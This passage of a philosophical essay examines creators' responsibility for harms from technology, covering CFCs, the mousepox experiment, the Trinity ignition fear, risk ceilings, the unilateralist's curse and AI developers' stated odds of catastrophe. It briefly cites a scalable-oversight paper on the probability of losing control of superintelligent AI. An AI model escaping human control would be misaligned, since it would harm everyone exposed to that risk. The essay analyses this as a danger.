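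DuPont kept its promise fourteen years after making it. The company is to blame for some of the CFCs it sold in the early 1980s, when it knew of the danger and had let the search for a replacement lapse, but not for those it sold in 1960.

### Bridgman and Douglas on the duty to look ahead

These verdicts assume that creators ought to look for harmful consequences. The physicist Percy Bridgman denied that scientists have this duty. His former student Robert Oppenheimer said in 1947 that the physicists who built the atomic bomb had "known sin". Jalloh (2024), in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*, quotes the answer Bridgman gave Time magazine: "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there." In a 1947 essay, Bridgman argued that understanding nature takes everything people have, so scientists can "accept no handicaps".

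As Jalloh explains, Douglas finds two arguments in Bridgman. In the strong one, knowledge matters more than anything else. Douglas replies that we would then let scientists test chemicals on our children, because this would be an effective way to learn how the chemicals affect people. Nobody accepts this, so we have to weigh knowledge against other values.

The weaker argument is more interesting.

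1. Scientific discoveries are of great value to society.
2. Scientists make them only if they are free to follow a problem wherever it leads.
3. A duty to consider harmful consequences would take that freedom away.
4. Other people can deal with the consequences once the discovery exists.
5. Therefore society does best to release scientists from the duty.

Researchers can pause to consider the dangers of their work without doing their field lasting harm. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. They met at Asilomar in California the following year, agreed on safety rules and resumed work. By 1978 researchers had engineered bacteria to make human insulin.

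A bigger problem for premise 4 is that, as Douglas observes, scientists make many consequential choices about methods and the interpretation of data that outsiders may not even know are choices. Before the first atomic test, Hans Bethe, a physicist on the project, checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, which a politician would not have thought to ask.

Bridgman apparently saw this himself. In March 1946 he wrote to Bethe about the planned bomb tests at Bikini Atoll, worried that the argument that the ocean could not explode might be weak. In the letter, which Jalloh reproduces, he says that the public might turn on science and destroy it if it later learned that scientists had not done everything in their power to guard against the danger. This troubled him more than the explosion, which would not much affect "a world of dead men". His priorities were odd, but the letter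 shows that he expected scientists to check for such dangers.

Jalloh defends Bridgman with a third reading, in which only the values of science count within science. A scientist may still weigh social consequences as a citizen, or choose to do war work, as Bridgman did when he measured how uranium and plutonium behave under high pressure for the bomb project. This reading makes Bridgman more consistent, but it doesn't help a creator facing blame, because we blame the whole person. If Bridgman could foresee a harm as a citizen, putting it out of his mind while doing physics doesn't excuse him.

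Douglas begins her own argument with everyone's duty not to be reckless or negligent. A job can release someone from part of that duty, but only where others have taken it on. Defence lawyers, for example, may keep quiet about a client's past crimes because the legal system assigns other people to uncover them. Nobody has taken over scientists' duty to think about consequences. Scientists could hand it over only to overseers who followed each project at every stage and had the power to change it, so they have to either keep the duty or give up much of the independence Bridgman prized.

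A duty to consider what one can reasonably foresee asks less of scientists than Bridgman feared. It asks little of someone like Otto Hahn in 1938, who could foresee very little, and Douglas expects that the vast majority of research should go on. The duty also doesn't free everyone else of responsibility. Voters who want a weapon can't leave the whole question to the people who know how to make it. *The Real Responsibilities of the Scientist* accuses the lay public of hating scientists, as it hates policemen and ministers, in order to shift responsibility for decisions onto them.

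The weak point in Douglas's account is her standard of foresight. She thinks it is easier to say what a reasonable scientist should foresee than what a reasonable citizen should, because scientists work in close communities that constantly discuss what their results imply. But if scientists in a field never ask how someone might misuse their results, one who doesn't ask is behaving as his colleagues would, and a standard drawn from the field will excuse him.

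### The mousepox experiment

Around the turn of the century, Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Australia were looking for a way to control mouse populations. They added a gene that affects the immune system to the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed even mice vaccinated against the ordinary one. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and people feared that a similar change might make the smallpox vaccine ineffective, as *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* explains.

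The researchers were not careless in the ordinary sense. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, their proposal went to a biosafety committee and then to a government advisory body. In it, they mentioned that the work might produce a virus lethal to the mice, but called this unlikely because earlier test mice had been genetically resistant. Jackson recalls that neither body raised concerns beyond routine containment. Before publishing, the team consulted two leading smallpox experts, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress the results. The government did not object, since the work broke no treaty. The paper appeared in February 2001.

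The Federation of American Scientists asks students whether the official approval cleared Jackson and Ramshaw of responsibility. By Douglas's test, it only partly did. The committees took over responsibility for judging whether the virus might escape, but before the experiment nobody seems to have taken over responsibility for judging what someone else might do with the result. Jackson notes that four earlier papers had described similar effects in a related virus. He means that his paper added little to the danger, but his remark also implies that a poxvirus specialist could have foreseen the result.

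I would call this mild negligence at most, and more the fault of the review system than of the two men. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the result to make a weapon, so any blame is for creating a risk, not for causing a catastrophe.

In *On Genies and Bottles*, Koepsell (2009) judges such work more harshly. He describes the Australians as tinkering to see what would happen. That is unfair, because they were trying to control a pest, but his main argument doesn't depend on their motives. Research ethics protects the people a scientist experiments on. He argues that if a result could endanger everyone, then humanity is in the position of an experimental subject, and scientists owe it similar care. In his view, they should hold back from spreading some kinds of knowledge and, in the worst cases, from seeking it.

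He offers a rough test that scores three things out of 100: the risk of the research (R), the likelihood that others will independently make and use the discovery (L), and the benefit of investigating now (P). The research is justifiable only if L + P is greater than R. For smallpox research after eradication, he suggests a risk of 90, a likelihood of 70 and a benefit of 10. L + P is then 80, which is less than 90, so the research fails the test.

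Under this sum, research with a risk of 90 and a likelihood of 95 would pass even if its benefit were zero. The chance that others will make a discovery is a reason to investigate it only if investigating would help to protect people, so likelihood should not simply be added to benefit. Koepsell's case for restraint does not depend on this arithmetic. A scientist who has good evidence of a specific threat may have reason to study it, but the thought that someone will eventually find the same thing would justify research into anything.

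Restraint in publishing is harder to defend in the mousepox case. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* reports that the Australian government thought publication safer largely because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it could do. Publication warns careless researchers but also informs malicious ones, and which effect is larger depends on how many there are of each and how much they learn from the paper. Publication also changes what others can foresee, since no poxvirus laboratory could claim innocent ignorance of the danger after February 2001.

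### Foreseeable misuse of AI

*The mousepox experience* (2009), an interview with Jackson and Ramshaw, notes that all techniques in the life sciences might be dual-use, meaning usable for both good and harm. Much the same is true of AI systems that can write, plan and analyse images. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that developers of civilian AI share responsibility for any reasonably foreseeable use, even if they never wanted it. Developers can't escape blame by refusing to think about how their systems might be used.

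Military use of civilian AI is easy to foresee because it has already happened. Trusilo and Danks describe a demonstration in which the defence contractor Palantir combined battlefield data with a language model from EleutherAI. They find no evidence that EleutherAI had designed the model for war. They call AI "omni-use" because it can improve almost any other technology.

But almost any use of a tool that can do almost anything is foreseeable, so the principle seems to make its developers responsible for everything done with it. Trusilo and Danks mention the comparison with hammers, whose makers we do not hold responsible for assaults. Every hammer manufacturer can foresee that some customer will hit somebody, so foreseeability cannot explain why we excuse them. The better explanation is that a hammer adds little to what an attacker could do with a brick, and that nobody can make a hammer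 that drives nails but cannot injure people. A developer's responsibility should likewise depend on how much the system adds to a person's power to do harm, and on whether the developer could reasonably have reduced that added power. By this standard, a developer bears little responsibility when an army uses its chatbot to tidy up supply lists, but a great deal when its system enables a novice to plan an attack he could not otherwise have planned.

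As one precaution, Trusilo and Danks propose that developers ask panels of non-experts and experts to attempt dangerous tasks with the system before release, and compare how well the two groups do. Such tests turn a vague expectation of misuse into knowledge of a particular danger. If a firm finds such a danger and releases the system unchanged, it can no longer plead ignorance. Avoiding the tests so as not to find out is wilful blindness.

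Their other precautions do less to reduce blame. They suggest hiding a digital watermark in a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that investigators can trace a misused copy to its developer. This helps only after harm has occurred, and only if investigators obtain the copy. They also want developers to monitor for conflict-related use, which is practical for a system that runs on the developer's own computers but not for one that anyone can download and run privately.

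### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a new technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. CFCs fit this pattern well. In 1930 General Motors could have dropped them at little cost but had no reason to. By 1974 manufacturers were producing about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two most common kinds.

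The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology's harms are hard to predict while the technology is still easy to change, and that it has become hard to change by the time the harms are known. Leaded petrol doesn't fit this pattern, because the warnings came before the first sale. A creator who appeals to the dilemma has to show that the knowledge was missing and that they didn't just ignore it.

Where creators could not have foreseen the harm, Collingridge's dilemma excuses them from blame for the early decision, but not from paying attention afterwards. Anyone who accepts that the effects of a technology tend to appear late has a reason to look for them early and to avoid commitments that would be hard to undo. Collingridge similarly recommended making decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out to be mistaken.

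Some properties of a technology show where to look for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. A substance that never breaks down will accumulate, a virus can spread beyond the people who first catch it, and software can be copied faster than anyone can recall it. The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also meant that the gas lasted long after it escaped from refrigerators and spray cans. Rowland began his work by asking where the gas went. Asking that required no knowledge of ozone chemistry, and from 1957 Lovelock had a detector sensitive enough to help answer it. DuPont did not invite other manufacturers to discuss the fate of CFCs in the environment until 1972, more than forty years after production began.

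## Knowingly running a small risk of catastrophe

Some creators look for dangers early enough to act on them, find one and go ahead anyway, so they cannot plead ignorance. Their defence is premise 4 of the case against responsibility, that a technology's benefits can justify a small chance of catastrophe. Most of them can also point out that the catastrophe did not happen.

That addition does not clear them. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and nobody is hurt, yet almost everyone would say the man wronged the stranger. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) reports that many philosophers accept a right not to be exposed to a risk of harm by others, as well as a right not to be harmed by them. The first right can't be absolute, though. Anyone who drives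 to the shops puts pedestrians at some risk, and Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* points out that an unqualified right of this kind would drastically restrict what people may do.

Smith's solution is to distinguish the risk of a harm in the sense of how probable it is from its risk in the sense of how abnormal the circumstances would have to be for it to happen. A careful driver kills a pedestrian only if something goes wrong, such as a burst tyre. If she instead wired a bomb under his house to a random-number generator with the same tiny chance of setting it off, it could explode without any malfunction. Most people would forgive her for driving but condemn her for planting the bomb.

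### The fear of igniting the air

In 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller asked whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would release energy and heat more air, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe described what followed in a 1991 interview with Horgan, recounted in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to go to his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Bethe did the calculations and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos. In Bethe's view, Konopinski's more detailed work settled the question before the first bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945.

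Compton was less sure. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that he and Oppenheimer talked it over at Compton's holiday home in Michigan and concluded that they needed more experiments. By the time of the test, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the calculations in a classified report the following year. They compared the energy that very hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. Where measurements were missing, they assumed the worst, for instance that nitrogen nuclei fuse about as often as their size allows. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell to about 1.6 at the most extreme temperatures, but no bomb then planned could heat the air that much. They admitted that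 the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still do catastrophic damage around the world. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion rates in the 1950s and found them lower than the three had assumed.

The figure usually cited in this story comes from an interview Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck, published in 1959. According to Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Compton said he would have stopped the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives the same limit. Horgan gives one in three million, about nine times smaller. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper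 on controlling advanced AI, gives three in 100,000, ten times larger, and calls the story apocryphal.

Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance of igniting the atmosphere. When Kent asked him about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up. Kent agrees that such a number could not have come from the 1946 report. But he infers that Compton probably did say it, because as far as he knows Compton never corrected Buck, and a man wrongly accused of risking humanity's destruction surely would have.

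If Compton meant what he said, he and Bethe were in different moral positions, although they supported the same test. Bethe had good grounds for thinking there was no risk to justify. Compton, who according to Bethe had not seen the calculations, thought there might be three chances in a million of killing everyone, and went ahead. He also told Buck that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run the chance of ending mankind, which is inconsistent with accepting any chance of it. Germany had also already surrendered by the time of the test.

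### What seven thousand expected deaths leave out

About 2.35 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to about 7,000 expected deaths, the average toll if the same gamble could be repeated many times. The Second World War killed about that many people every six hours on average. By this calculation, a test with a good chance of shortening the war by a day was easily worth the risk.

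Some physicists think it is a mistake to multiply a tiny probability of catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. Around 2000 there was public concern that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the Earth into strange matter. One group of physicists argued from astronomical evidence that the chance was below one in 50 million over ten years, and described the collider as safe. Kent multiplied that limit by the six billion people then alive and got an average of 120 deaths. Alvaro de Rújula, who led the group, called this calculation "absurd". Kent replies that no government would have approved a collider certain to kill 120 people, and that a gamble with everyone's life is at least as bad as the certain loss of the same average number of lives. He stresses that the group had calculated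 an upper limit and that the true risk may well be zero. But if a limit is the only reassurance available, people have to ask whether they would accept a risk that high.

The calculation for Trinity also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Kent supposes that humanity might last another billion years, with ten billion people alive at a time and each living for a century. That makes 10^17 lives, so a three-in-a-million risk of losing them all is an expected loss of 300 billion. Shortening the war by a day no longer comes close to balancing the risk. People who think that those who never exist lose nothing will reject this figure, and Kent concedes that it is hard to say who bears the loss. He suggests asking whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die; anyone who thinks it would cares about more than the number killed.

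A third omission is the chance that the calculation is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a scientist who calculates the probability of a catastrophe has really calculated it on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

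Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening given such a flaw, the real risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure. One in a thousand is not a harsh estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model under which between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones.

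Suppose there was one chance in a hundred that the physicists had overlooked something important before the Trinity test and, if they had, one chance in a thousand that the air would burn. The risk comes to one in 100,000, more than three times Compton's limit, even though the calculation gave zero. These inputs are guesses, but physicists at Los Alamos did sometimes overlook things. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb assumed that one form of lithium would add almost nothing to the explosion. The bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as they expected, and its fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

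Ord and colleagues note that a second, independent argument reduces this kind of doubt. Bethe offered one after the war, in an article that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists put online in 2020. He argued that even inside the sun, protons and carbon react so slowly that the carbon would last several million years, and that conditions in the material around a bomb are less favourable to such reactions than those in stars. This argument relies on some of the same nuclear physics as Konopinski's, but an arithmetical slip in Konopinski's work would not affect it.

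### When the benefits are large enough

The most natural test of whether a creator may take a risk is whether the expected good outweighs the expected harm. The smallpox vaccine, for example, killed one or two of every million people who received it for the first time, while the disease killed about three in ten of those who caught it. A health minister who banned the vaccine because it would certainly kill somebody would have caused far more deaths. When creators weigh the risk of building something, they are therefore entitled to count the people who would be harmed if it were not built.

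But some terrible bets pass the test. If a button had a 51 per cent chance of doubling everything good in the world for ever and a 49 per cent chance of killing everyone, pressing it would make the world slightly better on average, and so would pass. Pressing it again each time it lit up would pass too, but after ten presses the chance that anyone was still alive would be about one in 800.

Creators who appeal to a technology's benefits should compare it with the best alternative, which may be the same technology built later or more carefully. They tend to compare it with having nothing at all. Thomas Midgley could not justify leaded petrol by the value of smooth engines, because alcohol also stopped knocking. Kent thinks further theory and some cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have reduced the upper limit on Brookhaven's risk a great deal. If so, the value of the physics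 could justify only the risk that would have remained after a few years of that work.

### Consent and fair shares

Another test is whether the people who bear a risk have agreed to it or benefit from it. Test pilots agree to the danger. Pedestrians don't agree to the risk from each passing car, but most of them benefit from other people's driving because they also travel by road or eat food that arrives by lorry. This test explains why it is wrong to run a factory that poisons a village for the benefit of distant shareholders, even if the shareholders gain more than the villagers lose.

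Trinity failed this standard because of its fallout, whatever the risk that it would ignite the atmosphere. On the night of the test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) describes the decision General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, faced when a storm arrived that night. If he postponed the test, President Truman would begin talks with Stalin at Potsdam without knowing whether he had a bomb. If he waited only until the storm passed, the test would be much safer and he could still send Truman the result, but more local people would be awake and might see the secret operation. Groves did not warn the people living downwind or give them a choice.

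Requiring everyone's actual consent would be too strict, since a single objector could then forbid vaccines, aircraft and power stations. Requiring only that risks and benefits be shared fairly is too lenient, because it would allow a risk of extinction, which everyone shares equally, as long as the benefits were shared equally too. Looking at each person's risk separately doesn't help either, because Compton's gamble risked killing everyone together and ending any possibility of descendants. For each person, a three-in-a-million chance of death is about what a driver runs in several hundred miles, and few people would complain of that.

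### A limit that no benefit can buy

The remaining option is to set a ceiling on the risk and never exceed it, whatever the benefit. Kent derives one from British rules on nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the yearly risk of killing a handful of people below one in a million. Applying the same standard to a catastrophe that would kill everyone gives a ceiling of about one in a million billion a year. Counting future generations makes the ceiling ten million times lower.

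The best argument for a ceiling on acceptable risk is that creators are poor judges of their own risks. The physicists who reviewed the collider for Brookhaven at first wrote that an upper bound of roughly one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew this claim after Kent criticised it. If someone else had set a ceiling beforehand, the physicists could not have chosen their standard after seeing the result.

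Kent's figure is too low to use as a ceiling on acceptable risk, because no calculation is reliable enough to show that a risk falls below it. If one careful argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, the chance that a physicist has made such a mistake is far larger than the 10^-15 risk she calculates. A higher ceiling would still give the wrong answer in some cases. Suppose an asteroid has a one-in-ten chance of wiping us out, and the only rocket that could deflect it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an equal disaster. The risk from the rocket exceeds any sensible ceiling, but we should clearly launch it, because the asteroid is a hundred times more likely to wipe us out.

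So a ceiling on risk has to apply to the risk a project adds minus any risk it removes. It must also cover all such projects together, because a thousand projects that each carry a one-in-a-million risk carry a combined risk of about one in a thousand.

A creator who passes only one of these tests has not yet justified the risk, and the button passes only the first. The vaccine passes all three, at least where people are free to refuse it, because it saves many more people than it kills, protects those who take the risk, and leaves the population much safer.

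### Jonas and the bad forecast

The philosopher Hans Jonas wanted a stricter rule for technologies that threaten everyone. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that when experts disagree about the long-term effects of such a technology, we should give the bad forecast priority over the good one.

1. Modern technology can put the existence of humanity at stake.
2. Nobody can predict its distant effects with confidence, so both hopeful and gloomy forecasts will be available.
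3. A person may gamble with what is his own, but nobody owns the future of humanity.
4. People can live without the greatest good, but not with the greatest evil.
5. Therefore we should act as though the bad forecast were true, unless taking the risk is the only way to avert something equally bad.

The exception in the conclusion would permit the asteroid launch but rule out gambling with humanity's existence to make life better.

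Critics object that every option has a bad forecast. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this complaint about strong versions of the precautionary principle, which calls for protective measures before the evidence of danger is conclusive. Banning a new drug may kill the patients it would have cured, so a rule against any risk of serious harm would rule out both the drug and the ban. Jonas has a partial answer, because a missed cure is a tragedy but does not end humanity. His answer is weaker for technologies such as engineered viruses for vaccine research, which might cause a global pandemic or prevent one.

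Another objection to Jonas's rule is that frightening forecasts are easy to produce and often wrong. According to BBVA OpenMind, a website run by a Spanish bank, recombinant DNA research turned out less dangerous than biologists had feared in the 1970s, and some of them came to resent the fuss. But their pause lasted less than a year, a short delay worth accepting to check the danger. A more serious problem is that Jonas sets no minimum standard of evidence. Konopinski and his colleagues conceded a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some way they had not considered. If a bare possibility were enough to forbid the test, no calculation could have permitted it. The bad forecast deserves priority only once someone can describe a mechanism that survives expert criticism, as Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did for CFCs in 1974.

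### Two laboratories and one outbreak

Two laboratories grow the same lethal virus behind the same kind of worn door seal. Both directors have read an engineer's warning about the seal and put off the repair to save money. One seal fails on a Sunday, when nobody is there, and the virus dies without infecting anyone. The other fails on a Monday, when staff are at work, and the virus kills thousands of people.

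In 1976 Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel introduced the term "moral luck" for cases like this. We blame the second director much more than the first, although neither controlled the day on which the seal failed. This conflicts with our inclination to say that people are to blame only for what they control. The law makes a similar distinction in comparable cases. In England the maximum sentence for dangerous driving is two years in prison, but for causing death by dangerous driving it is life.

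The philosopher Michael Zimmerman's solution is probably the best. The second director is to blame for more things, the deaths as well as the risk, but she is no more to blame as a person, because she behaved no worse than the first. The victims' families can demand an explanation, and perhaps compensation, from her, but nobody can demand these from the first director.

A creator who took an unjustified risk can't defend himself by pointing out that nothing happened. If the risk was extinction, every reckless creator who could ever be questioned would have this excuse, because nobody would be left to question him if the catastrophe had happened.

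### Five teams and one mistake

The risk also depends on how many people could take it. Suppose five teams could each build the same device, which would do more harm than good. Each team judges honestly and independently, and has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that the device is safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 67 per cent. With ten teams it is about 89 per cent.

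When any one of several agents can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone, and this can lead to harm even if none of them is selfish or careless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If each of N independent agents has a probability p of mistakenly deciding to act, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In 1859, for example, many landowners could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, who thought a few could do little harm, imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

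Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position should become less willing to act alone, enough to cancel the effect. They might pool their evidence, demand a wider margin of safety as the number of other agents rises, or vote. If the five teams follow the majority, the device goes ahead only when at least three of them make the mistake, a chance of about 6 per cent. These figures hold only if the teams err independently. If they all rely on the same faulty study, they will tend to be wrong together, and a vote will help much less.

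The obvious objection is that many great advances came from people who ignored the majority, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this case. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might not have made history better, but they reply that bold successes may be easier to remember than bold failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independence so much that encouraging it did good. Ellsberg's case also differs from that of a team that builds a lethal virus, because a democracy can recover from a leak that turns out to be a mistake, and so can let dissenters try.

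The curse also affects blame. A team that doesn't know anyone else has considered the device may have made an honest mistake. But a team that knows four competent teams looked at the same device and stopped has strong evidence that its own judgement is wrong, and is negligent if it ignores that evidence.

### AI developers who state the odds

Some leaders of AI companies have estimated the danger themselves. In February 2025 Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, put the chance of annihilation at 20 per cent. That September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a public statement in 2023 that gave no figure but ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All four continued to develop AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in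 *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, observe that most experts who warn of an existential threat from AI do not call it highly probable, only too uncertain to dismiss. Musk and Amodei went further by putting a number on the danger.

These numbers are guesses, but even a sceptic who is 99 per cent sure that Musk's fear is baseless, and would otherwise accept his figure, should put the chance of annihilation at 0.2 per cent, more than 600 times Compton's limit. Taken at face value, Musk's figure implies about 1.6 billion expected deaths among people now alive. That figure covers the whole industry, but even if xAI accounts for just a hundredth of the danger, its share is about 16 million expected deaths.

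Developers first point to the benefits. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei suggested that powerful AI could compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten. This is a serious argument, because about 60 million people die every year and some of them would live if cures came sooner. But it has to justify building AI now rather than a little later. Sixty million is about 0.7 per cent of the world's population. If a year's delay for more safety work reduced the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would on average save more lives than were lost by waiting, even if AI would otherwise have prevented every death that year. To reject such a delay because of the benefits, someone who puts the danger at 20 per cent would have to believe that a year of work could hardly reduce it. A company can answer that its own pause would not delay its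 rivals, but that is a separate argument from the benefits of AI.

Their second reply is that careful developers improve the odds by doing safety research on the most advanced systems. If that is true, building AI resembles launching the rocket at the asteroid, and both Jonas and a sensible ceiling could allow it. But each company has judged this for itself. Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google with the technology. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI over differences about its direction and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk, by then a fierce critic of OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. Each group of founders thought it would be the careful one, and they can't all have been right. We would expect this pattern from the unilateralist's curse, and the problem is worse because the people making the judgement stood to become very rich.

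Musk also gave a more personal reply at a product launch in July 2025, saying that even if AI turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it. That might be a reason for him to accept the risk, but it doesn't justify imposing it on anyone else. People who accept a chatbot's terms of service have not consented to a one-in-five chance of annihilation, and people who have never used a chatbot would die too.

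Smith's distinction strengthens the case against the developers. A careful driver can say that something would have to go wrong for her to hurt anybody. Musk puts the chance of annihilation at one in five, so on his figures it would not be a freak accident. The risk may also recur with each new system. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* calls the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent AI the "Compton constant". If each new system carried a 1 per cent chance of this, the chance of still being in control would fall to about 50 per cent after 69 systems.

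A developer who believes these odds and continues is justified only if his work lowers the total risk, and he owes the people he exposes evidence of this that outsiders can check. Without that evidence he is already reckless, even if nothing goes wrong, and so is an investor who has heard the same figures and funds the work. Druzin and colleagues argue that international law requires governments to regulate AI because it may threaten life, even without scientific certainty. Governments that fail to do so share the blame, but their failure does not entitle a company to decide how much risk everyone else must bear.

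## If someone else would have built it, or many people did

AI companies often say that stopping would achieve nothing because their rivals would carry on. Many earlier creators said much the same. This is premise 3 of the case against responsibility, that if the creator had refused, someone else would soon have built the same thing. People who worked on very large projects make a different argument, that thousands of others took part and any one person's share was too small to matter.

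The fact that others were ready to do the same work is a strange reason to excuse the person who did it first. Someone else often would have done it, at least where the work is a discovery. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone.

### Glover's weapons scientist

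In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, a Polish translation of his 1975 paper, the British philosopher Glover (2003) imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that his country would do better to drop the research, but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job if he refused it. Glover points out that a hired killer could use the same excuse, since somebody else is always willing to do the work. Few people would accept it from the killer, but anyone who judges acts wholly by their consequences will find it hard to answer.

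Glover judges acts by their consequences, so he looks for consequences the scientist has overlooked. A scientist who cares about doing good would probably find more useful work elsewhere than the rival applicant would. If he refuses the job on principle, colleagues who respect him may think a little worse of weapons research, whereas applicants who were turned down would only grumble about the shortage of posts. He can also campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. And if he takes the job intending to work slowly, he will have to deceive his employers every day, and people who lie constantly in one part of their lives find it hard not to lie in the others.

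Effects like these can reinforce themselves, which Glover calls a spiral. His example is a failing currency, where confidence drops as fewer people buy it, so even fewer want to. Refusals might spread in a similar way if each one made the next seem less eccentric. Glover admits that nobody can predict where a spiral will begin. He also admits that for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, all these effects together may not be reason enough to refuse the job, in which case Glover's own view would allow him to take it.

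### George's job offer

Bernard Williams had discussed a very similar case two years earlier, in his half of Smart and Williams (1973), *Utilitarianism for and against*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife's job supports the family but is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research. The older man replies that if George refuses, the post will certainly go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and would push the work along faster.

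Williams thinks a utilitarian has to tell George to take the job, and has to find the answer obvious. He objects that this leaves out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does". Under utilitarianism, a person is just as responsible for a disaster he fails to prevent as for one he brings about. Williams calls this negative responsibility and uses another case to show why it is odd. Jim, a visitor to a South American town, finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier named Pedro will kill all twenty. Jim could have prevented nineteen of those deaths, but he does not make Pedro shoot. Likewise, if George refuses the job and the other chemist develops a deadlier gas, the gas is the other chemist's work.

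Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover suspects the principle is self-regarding, because other people suffer so that the refuser can avoid doing wrong. He retells a story from Dostoevsky in which an angel is pulling an old woman out of a lake of fire by an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners cling to her, she kicks them away, shouting that it is her onion, and the onion breaks.

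Glover is probably right about Jim, and he may be right about George, but both cases are about what to do before the harm happens. Suppose George takes the job for the salary, works hard at it, and the army uses his gas on a town. The survivors have a complaint against George, not against the chemist who would otherwise have got the job, and George can't answer it by saying that the other chemist would have made the gas anyway.

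The same goes for credit. Effective Altruism Concepts borrows an example from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in which a surgeon performs a hundred life-saving operations. If another surgeon would otherwise have filled her post, fewer than a hundred extra lives were saved because she took it, and somebody choosing a career ought to take that into account. But her patients still owe their lives to her, not to the surgeon who would have replaced her. By the same reasoning, George is still to blame even if someone else would willingly have taken his place.

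So premise 5 of the case against responsibility, that a person is to blame only if he could have made a difference, is too strong. A gangster's hired killer is guilty even if the gangster had a second killer ready. But the fact that someone else would have done the work can give a person a justification for doing it. If George took the job to slow the research down, and did slow it down, he has a serious justification to offer the survivors. In offering it, though, he accepts that he has to answer for the gas, and the justification fails if he didn't slow the research.

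### When refusing lowers the risk

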